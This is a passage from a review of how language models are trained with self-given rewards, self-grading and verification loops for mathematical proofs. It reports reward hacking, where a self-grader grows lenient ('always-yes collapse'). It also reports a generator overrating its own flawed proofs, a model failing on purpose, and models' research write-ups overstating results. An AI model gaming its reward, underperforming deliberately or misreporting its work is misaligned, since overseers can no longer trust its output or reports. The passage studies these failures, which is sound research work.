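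The 92 percent figure makes this explanation look stronger than it is. The model's accuracy was about 13 percent, so giving every output a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87 percent of the time and taught the model nothing. Whenever the label is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. In the third case, three-quarters of the rewards are correct, but the update still favors 15 over 27. The useful signal must come mainly from problems where the vote is right.

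The measured gains were nevertheless large:

| Model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% | 40.2% | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 10.0% | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8% | 0% | 40.8% | 51.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.7% | 69.2% | 89.6% | 90.9% |

These models trained on the test questions without the answers, so their scores should be compared with those of a model that trained on the same questions with the answers, rather than one that sees the questions for the first time. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did nearly as well when trained with the vote as with the real answers. It also improved on tests it had not trained on.

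### Letting the model grade its own answers

Certainty and voting don't require the model to judge anything explicitly. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, had the model grade its own responses to instructions with several requirements. If a user wants a list of three points that mentions Paris and avoids the word "travel", the checklist has three items. The basic reward is the share that the response satisfies:

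reward = (1/K) Σₖ vₖ

Here K is the number of items, and vₖ is 1 if the grader accepts item k and 0 if it doesn't. A response that meets two of the three requirements earns 2/3. In the self-grading version, a response earns 1 if it meets every requirement and a scaled-down share if it meets only some.

Judging each requirement separately can be more reliable than judging the whole response at once. GPT-OSS-20B, which served as an outside grader in other experiments, recognized 87 percent of satisfied requirements when it checked them separately, but only 48 percent of fully correct responses when it gave a single verdict on each. The drawback is that incomplete responses earn some credit.

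Self-grading failed at first. The model's score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9 percent to 55.1 percent over 400 training steps. The same weights produce the responses and the grades, so training can raise the reward by making the grader more lenient. Dash and colleagues call the result "always-yes collapse".

They stabilized training by having the grader judge each checklist item several times, training it on examples with known labels and on the model's recent responses, and penalizing it for marking items as satisfied in responses that had failed overall. The model then reached 77.0 percent after 100 steps, a gain of about three points. It reached 84.2 percent after 500 steps with GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, and 88.9 percent with a program that checked the rules exactly. Because the runs differ in length, they don't give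 a precise measure of how much self-grading lowers the score. The stabilized version also relied on external feedback from the labelled examples and on checklists written by another model, R1-0528.

### Gains that turn into losses

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gains from rewarding certainty last. They trained several Qwen models on the MATH problems that Zhao and colleagues had used. The table shows the models' accuracy on MATH500 with self-certainty as the reward.

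| Model | Start | 20 steps | 40 steps | 60 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |

Four of the five models ended below their starting point, including the version of Qwen2.5-3B that had already been trained to follow instructions, which never improved. Only the model with extra mathematical pretraining kept improving.

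The early gain of Qwen2.5-3B came from formatting. At the start, it gave 291 right answers, but 31 of them were in the wrong format and didn't count. After 20 steps, it gave 289, all but one in the right format. After 40 steps, it gave fewer right answers. The paper reports 235, but the detailed counts add up to 261, which also matches the reported accuracy, so two columns were probably swapped.

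The reward also discouraged reflection. Words such as "but", "wait" and "check" tend to appear where the model is uncertain, so a reward for certainty makes them rarer. Their frequency in Qwen3-1.7B's responses fell by more than a third over 80 training steps. R1-Zero's training, which rewarded correct answers, had the opposite effect.

In one published example, Qwen3-1.7B has to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. Before training, it finds the right answer, −13x + 3, and confirms it by substituting x = 1 and x = −1, but then keeps reconsidering how to write the answer until it reaches the length limit. After 40 training steps with an entropy reward, it solves the problem briefly and correctly. After 80 steps, it adds the terms incorrectly, gets −5x + 3, and stops without doing the check that would have caught the mistake.

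The summary of *No Free Lunch* overstates how general the decline is. With a reward for low entropy at each token, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1 to 78.8 percent on MATH500 over the same 80 steps. The results for Qwen2.5-3B also conflict with those of Zhao and colleagues, who report that performance under self-certainty training stayed near its peak for two passes through the data, or about 117 steps. The two groups used the same data, batch size and drift penalty, and similar prompts. The difference, which neither paper explains, suggests that success depends on details such as the learning rate or the software.

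### Gains from random rewards

A second problem is that some models improve even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and five rewards. The model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500 before this training.

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Most common answer | 27.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
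| Random, with a 50% chance of 1 | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

In the first two rows, majority voting did almost as well as the answer key, but it beat rewards assigned by coin toss by less than six points. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the model's training data, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

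Random and wrong rewards produced little or no gain on Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. When Shao and colleagues tried TTRL on ten models, it worked consistently on Qwen but often failed on the others. Zuo and colleagues report gains on several Llama and Mistral models, so TTRL doesn't work only on Qwen, but most of those gains were smaller than Qwen's.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to reason by writing Python code, which it can't run. Before training, 65 percent of its answers contained such code, and 60.9 percent of those were correct, compared with 28.0 percent of the others. Training raised the share of answers with code above 90 percent, even with random rewards. This can't be the whole explanation, because if both accuracy rates had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised overall accuracy by only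 11.5 points, about half of the gain from random rewards.

A random reward favors no output on average, so it is also unclear how it can strengthen a habit. The revised version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 before clipping takes effect. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never stops it from rising. Random updates can therefore favor what the model already tends to write.

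*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect rewards, lists this explanation as one of three still in dispute. The second is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that random rewards make the model retrieve memorized answers. The third explanation is that stronger models benefit more, whatever their model family.

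In a more controlled test, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of the same OLMo-2 model on identical responses with identical random rewards. The only difference was that one checkpoint had already trained on another 5 billion tokens, yet the results differed. So what a model learns from a random reward depends on its earlier training, and not only on which responses are rewarded.

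A gain on one model family is therefore weak evidence that a self-given reward carries useful information. A convincing test would include a random reward as a control, models from several families, and problems written after the models' training data was collected. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples, a comparison that needs no further training.

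### Why judging has to beat generating

*No Free Lunch* also proves, under simplifying assumptions, that rewards for certainty lower a model's entropy. In its simplified account of training, each update multiplies an output's probability by exp(η × advantage), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

We can apply the same rule to majority voting. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 60 percent, a second answer 30 percent and all others combined 10 percent. The vote rewards the top answer. With η = 1, three updates raise its probability to 97 percent and reduce the second answer's to 2 percent, whether or not the top answer is right.

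Suppose there are 100 such problems, and the favorite is right on 70 and the second answer on the other 30. Accuracy starts at 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 51 percent and rises toward 70 percent. If the favorite were right on only 40 and the second answer on the other 60, accuracy would start at 42 percent and fall toward 40 percent. Training helps only if there is a generation-verification gap, meaning that the vote is right more often than a single answer. Training also makes the model almost never give the right answer on problems where the vote is wrong.

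This limit isn't strict, because a real model can apply what it learns on one problem to others, which improves later votes. A small Qwen model that Zuo and colleagues trained on AMC, another mathematics competition, ended more than 20 points above its original majority-vote accuracy. But some of that gain may not come from better reasoning. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the same model originally scored 25.9 percent and wrote about 2,300 tokens on average, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it scored 71.2 percent with about 620 tokens, so it had probably also learned to finish its answers within the limit.

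Song and colleagues found that the generation-verification gap can be absent, especially in small models or when the task is to retrieve facts.

An experiment by Dash and colleagues connects the gap to training. They used a frozen copy of the starting model as the grader, so the grader could not become more lenient during training. After 200 steps, the model scored 73.8 percent on IFEval, compared with 73.9 percent at the start. With the same checklists but GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, it scored 82.4 percent. Training did not collapse, but the model's own judgments evidently carried too little information to improve its responses.

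### Attempts to prevent collapse

Even a model that starts with a useful gap can lose it during training. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a period in TTRL when the right answer is no longer the majority answer and the reward stops being reliable. Its method, TTRL-Guard, tracks how dominant the leading answer to each problem is and how often it has recently changed, neither of which requires an answer key. But a stable, dominant answer can still be wrong, and these measures alone can't detect that.

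*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against basing the reward only on the answer that wins the vote, because this discards all information about the other answers, one of which may be correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses tools to check answers before the vote decides the reward. These checks can keep a popular wrong answer from winning, but they make the feedback external.

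*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (October 2026) tries to sustain training with internal feedback alone. It replaces the average self-certainty of an output with comparisons between outputs at several levels of certainty, and applies the resulting reward selectively. The paper reports larger gains than earlier internal rewards. The reward still comes entirely from the model's own probabilities, so the method has no independent way to detect the model's confident errors.

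## Long loops of solving, checking and revising

Neither a model's certainty nor an answer key is a reliable training reward for mathematical proofs. A proof often has no final number to compare with a known one, so a grader has to judge the argument itself. Even where a final answer exists, a match doesn't show that the reasoning is sound. One base model that Yue and colleagues tested reached the right answer, 73, through two mistakes that cancelled each other out.

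*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often accept proofs with obvious flaws. Such a model is no better at checking proofs than at writing them, so it has no generation-verification gap to exploit. DeepSeek therefore trained a model to judge proofs before training it to write them.

### Training a model to grade proofs

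DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had an earlier model write proofs for them. Mathematicians graded a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one.

Another model, called the verifier, then learned through GRPO to list a proof's faults and give it a grade. If the mathematicians' grade was s and the verifier's was s′, the verifier earned

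1 − |s′ − s|

as long as its output had the right format. If a proof deserved 0, a grade of 0.5 earned half the reward and a grade of 1 earned nothing.

This reward depends only on the grade, so a verifier could correctly give a bad proof a 0 while listing faults that don't exist. Such a list would be useless for revising the proof. To prevent this, mathematicians also graded the verifier's analyses, and DeepSeek used their grades to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the listed faults are real and justify the grade. The verifier's reward is multiplied by the meta-verifier's score.

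The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so the verifier may partly have learned to satisfy the meta-verifier.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

DeepSeek then trained a proof generator, using the verifier's grade as the reward. The generator could use the verifier's comments to improve a proof. But when it had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults.

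The researchers therefore rewarded both parts of the response:

R = F × [0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)M]

In the table, s is the verifier's grade for the proof and s′ is the generator's own grade for it. M is the meta-verification score for the generator's written self-assessment, and F is 1 if the format is right and 0 if it isn't. The table gives the reward when F and M are both 1.

| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade: 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
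|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

For any proof, the generator gets the highest reward by assessing its own work accurately. A failed proof gets a reward of at most 0.24, so the generator can't gain by failing on purpose, as the model did in one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Its best strategy is to find and fix as many faults as it can before it finishes.

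However, the reward doesn't encourage the generator to express doubt. Suppose a proof has a 60 percent chance of being right and a 40 percent chance of being fatally flawed. With M at 1, a self-assigned grade of 1 earns an average of 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144 for the assessment, while a grade of 0.5 earns 0.12, so the generator does better by calling the proof complete. A single favorable self-assessment may therefore mean only that the proof is more likely right than wrong.

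DeepSeek trained the verifier and generator in turn. As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to find, so the researchers ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used meta-verification to confirm the faults it reported. A proof was given the lowest of its grades if meta-verification confirmed enough of the analyses behind that grade, and a grade of 1 if no check found a real fault. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders entirely.

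The training still depended on external feedback, because the model learned what a good proof looks like from mathematicians' grades. But the final generator can also verify proofs, so the corrections it makes when answering are intrinsic.

### Revising and searching for proofs

In the simpler of two procedures, the model writes a proof and a self-assessment, then receives this output and revises it. It stops when it gives itself full marks or has made eight attempts. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the proofs improved substantially with more attempts. Choosing the proof with the highest self-assigned grade from 32 runs gave much better results than the average run.

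DeepSeek's own verifier graded these proofs, so the results are weaker evidence than grades from mathematicians would be. Some of the gain also comes from having more tokens to work with, because on hard problems the model often detects that its proof is incomplete but can't repair it within the 128,000-token limit.

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek used a much larger search. The model starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. In each round, it takes the 64 proofs with the best average grades and pairs each with eight of its checks, preferring those that report faults. It then writes a new proof from each of the 512 pairs. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. If every new proof also gets 64 checks, the model generates about 33,000 outputs per round.

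Mathematicians graded the best proofs from this search. CMO is the China Mathematical Olympiad, and Putnam is a North American contest for undergraduates.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| CMO 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores are high enough for gold medals. On the Putnam, the model scored 118 of 120 points, while the best human score was 90. The CMO and Putnam problems had been public for about a year, so the model may have seen solutions in training.

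The fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model typically found real faults in its own work.

### An Olympiad pipeline made of prompts

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had already solved five of the six IMO problems without any training. They used prompts to give one model, at first Gemini 2.5 Pro, several roles:

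1. As the solver, the model writes a proof. The prompt asks for partial results if it can't find a complete solution.
2. It reviews the proof and tries to improve it.
3. As the verifier, it checks every step and writes a bug report but doesn't fix anything. The report separates critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in justification.
4. In an optional step, it reviews the bug report and removes false alarms.
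5. As the solver again, it revises the proof using the report, and the loop returns to step 3.

The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier's check five times. If serious faults persist, the pipeline stops, and the procedure can restart from a new proof.

The pipeline later solved the same five problems with Grok-4 and GPT-5, also without web search or code. The researchers compared this with results from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent contests. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions and choose the best one, which gave scores of 31.6 percent for Gemini, 21.4 percent for Grok-4 and 38.1 percent for GPT-5.

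This comparison probably doesn't use equal amounts of computation. Huang and Yang don't report how many times they ran the procedure on each problem. In the first experiments, they also gave Gemini hints to use induction on one problem and analytic geometry on another. It later solved both without hints, but with more computation.

A second contest gives better evidence. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code came out. The pipeline scored 94.5 percent, enough for third place among 434 participants. Gemini alone scored 57.7 percent, which would have placed it 92nd.

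The pipeline failed on the sixth IMO problem with all three models. The problem asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a grid except for one square in each row and column. Gemini's proof assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares in its rows. But a tile that spans several rows can be left of the uncovered square in one row and right of it in another.

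### Why checking worked this time

Prompted refinement mostly failed on reasoning tasks in 2023, when models overlooked their own errors. Newer models are better at finding them, as the comparison of o3 with GPT-4 showed. Huang and Yang write that their verifier rarely missed a critical error, though they didn't measure how often this happened.

The models also had more room to improve. If we treat Gemini's 31.6 percent as its starting accuracy, revision helps whenever the share of wrong answers it fixes is more than about half the share of right answers it breaks. GPT-4 started at 95.5 percent on GSM8K, so its fix rate would have had to be more than 21 times its break rate.

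Checking a proof several times before accepting it also helps. Suppose 30 of 100 proofs are right and a check passes 90 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. The table shows which proofs a loop would accept under different rules.

| Rule | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| One pass | 27 | 21 | 56% |
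| Five passes | 17.7 | 0.2 | 99% |
| Five passes, but the verifier never sees the flaw in 7 wrong proofs | 17.7 | 7.2 | 71% |

Requiring five passes makes an accepted proof much more trustworthy, but it also rejects 12 correct proofs. The loop can tolerate these rejections because it can revise those proofs or start again. Most of the 2023 experiments instead scored the revised answer to every question, including questions the model had already answered correctly.

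As the last row shows, repeated checks can catch a flaw that the verifier sometimes misses, but not one that it always misses. The solver and verifier are the same model in this pipeline, so they may share such blind spots.

A strict rule also requires a verifier that rarely reports faults that aren't there. If each check passed 90 percent of correct proofs, only about one in a thousand of them would pass 64 checks in a row. At 99 percent, about half would. Meta-verification, which discourages false reports of faults, was therefore important to DeepSeek's search, and the optional review of bug reports serves a similar purpose in the prompted pipeline.

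Huang and Yang didn't test the parts of their pipeline separately, so we don't know how much each contributes. Some of the improvement may simply come from more thinking tokens. In the first step, Gemini almost always used up its 32,768 thinking tokens, and the second step gave it another 32,768 to continue.

### Letting many small corrections add up

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* whether a small model with a poor verifier could also benefit from a long loop. They used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1-0528. The smaller model had failed on 9 of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, even with a majority vote over 128 attempts.

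In their loop, the model solves a problem, writes a short report on its solution, and solves the problem again using the report. It revises its solution every round, whatever the report's conclusion. The researchers ran 64 copies of the loop for up to 80 rounds and took a majority vote over the answers from each copy's last ten rounds.

They treat each copy as a random process that moves between right and wrong answers to one problem. As revisions continue, the share of copies with the right answer approaches a fixed limit. That limit is above one-half if a copy is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to replace a right one with a wrong one, and a majority vote over many copies will then almost certainly be right.

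Suppose the fix rate is 2 percent, the break rate is 1 percent, and every copy starts with a wrong answer. The share of copies with the right answer approaches 67 percent, but it is only about 18 percent after ten rounds and 61 percent after 80. The process can therefore be very slow on hard problems.

The loop solved five of the nine problems. The table gives the share of right answers before and after.

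| Problem | Single attempts | Last ten rounds | Vote right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of a hexagon | 18.1% | 80.2% | Yes |
| Circles in a triangle | 6.3% | 65.3% | Yes |
| Sequence of fractions | 7.5% | 40.2% | Yes |
| Point in a pentagon | 0% | 25.2% | Yes |
| Regions of a disk | 7.5% | 20.0% | Yes |
| Minimum of a function | 3.8% | 6.3% | No |
| Rectangles in a 12-sided figure | 0.6% | 0.2% | No |
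| Sums of three cubes | 0.6% | 0% | No |
| Intersections of two graphs | 0% | 0% | No |

In three of the five successes, most of the answers were still wrong, but the vote worked because the wrong answers were scattered while the right ones were the same. The theory also requires the model to correct its answer at least occasionally, and there was no sign that it could on the last two problems in the table.

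Across all 60 problems, the accuracy of a single copy rose from 82.8 to 89.3 percent on the 2024 exam and from 74.4 to 83.4 percent on the 2025 exam. These figures are averages over individual copies, so voting over more independent attempts could not have raised them. But one copy's 80 rounds can use about 10 million tokens, so 64 copies could use up to about 640 million on a single problem, compared with at most about 8 million for the original 128 attempts.

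The pentagon problem shows how rough the corrections can be. The task is to find the smallest possible total distance from a point to the five corners. In one printed example, the model's first answer is 38 + 21√3, or about 74.37. In its check, the model tries the point (10, 10), gives a lower total of 70.07 and rejects the solution.

The verdict is right despite an error in the calculation. The total at that point is about 71.8, and no point can have a total as low as 70.07, because the minimum is 38 + 19√3, or about 70.91. In its revision, the model writes that 38 + 19√3 "is not possible in this pentagon configuration" and then gives it as the answer. This counts as a success when only the final answer is graded, but a grader of proofs would not accept it.

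Liu and colleagues also tried Huang and Yang's loop on the same nine problems, and it solved only two. Some runs gave up after ten failed checks in a row, and others accepted a wrong answer after five passes. The researchers prove that even without the rule for giving up, a run that starts with a wrong answer has at most an even chance of ending with a right one if

α⁵ ≥ g

where α is the chance that a wrong answer passes one check and g is the chance that a revision fixes it. If wrong answers pass 60 percent of the time, α⁵ is 7.8 percent, so the model would have to fix more than 7.8 percent of its wrong answers per round to have any hope of beating even odds. A stopping rule that works well with a strong verifier can therefore do harm with a weak one.

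### Where a proof checker takes over

In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level mathematics problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that the correctness of proofs for such problems "is hard to establish without expert review".

A computer can take over much of this work if the proof is in a formal language such as Lean. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already checked. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In August, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra found ten new results and then translated each argument into Lean.

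On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so about one in eleven led to a published result. The average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

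Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), and the announcement doesn't describe a loop like DeepSeek's. If the model checked and revised its proofs, it probably did much of this within one long run, whereas earlier systems needed an outside program to schedule the rounds.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. A model that could solve open problems had missed the kind of mistake that students make and carried it into later work. Three papers out of 722 is a small share, but it includes only the errors found within a day.

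OpenAI also published Lean versions of many of the proofs. Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign even if the model had found it convincing. For the other papers, readers have to rely on the model's own checking or on experts. OpenAI warned in its notes on the release that results without a formal proof may contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

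When a model uses Lean's error messages to repair a proof, the feedback is external, as it was when o3 ran its programs. The model still has to find the repair, but Lean checks whether the proof is correct.

### When models report on their own research

Machine learning research has no equivalent of Lean for checking a conclusion. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models hadn't seen. The human method uses a model's own earlier mistakes to train it.

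The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time but achieved at most 15 percent of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", refers to the models' write-ups, which overstated the results.

The models had external feedback here, since each experiment returned a measured score. The score can show whether a method improved a model, but it doesn't stop the models from describing a small gain as a large one. DeepSeek's reward penalizes such overstatement in proofs, but it depends on a verifier trained on experts' grades. Epoch's early results concern only one human method, so we can't infer from them how often models overstate their findings in general.

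*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* supports the claim in its title with early evidence from two case studies. Many earlier evaluations had found that agents could make progress on research tasks, but only on narrow ones where success is easy to verify.
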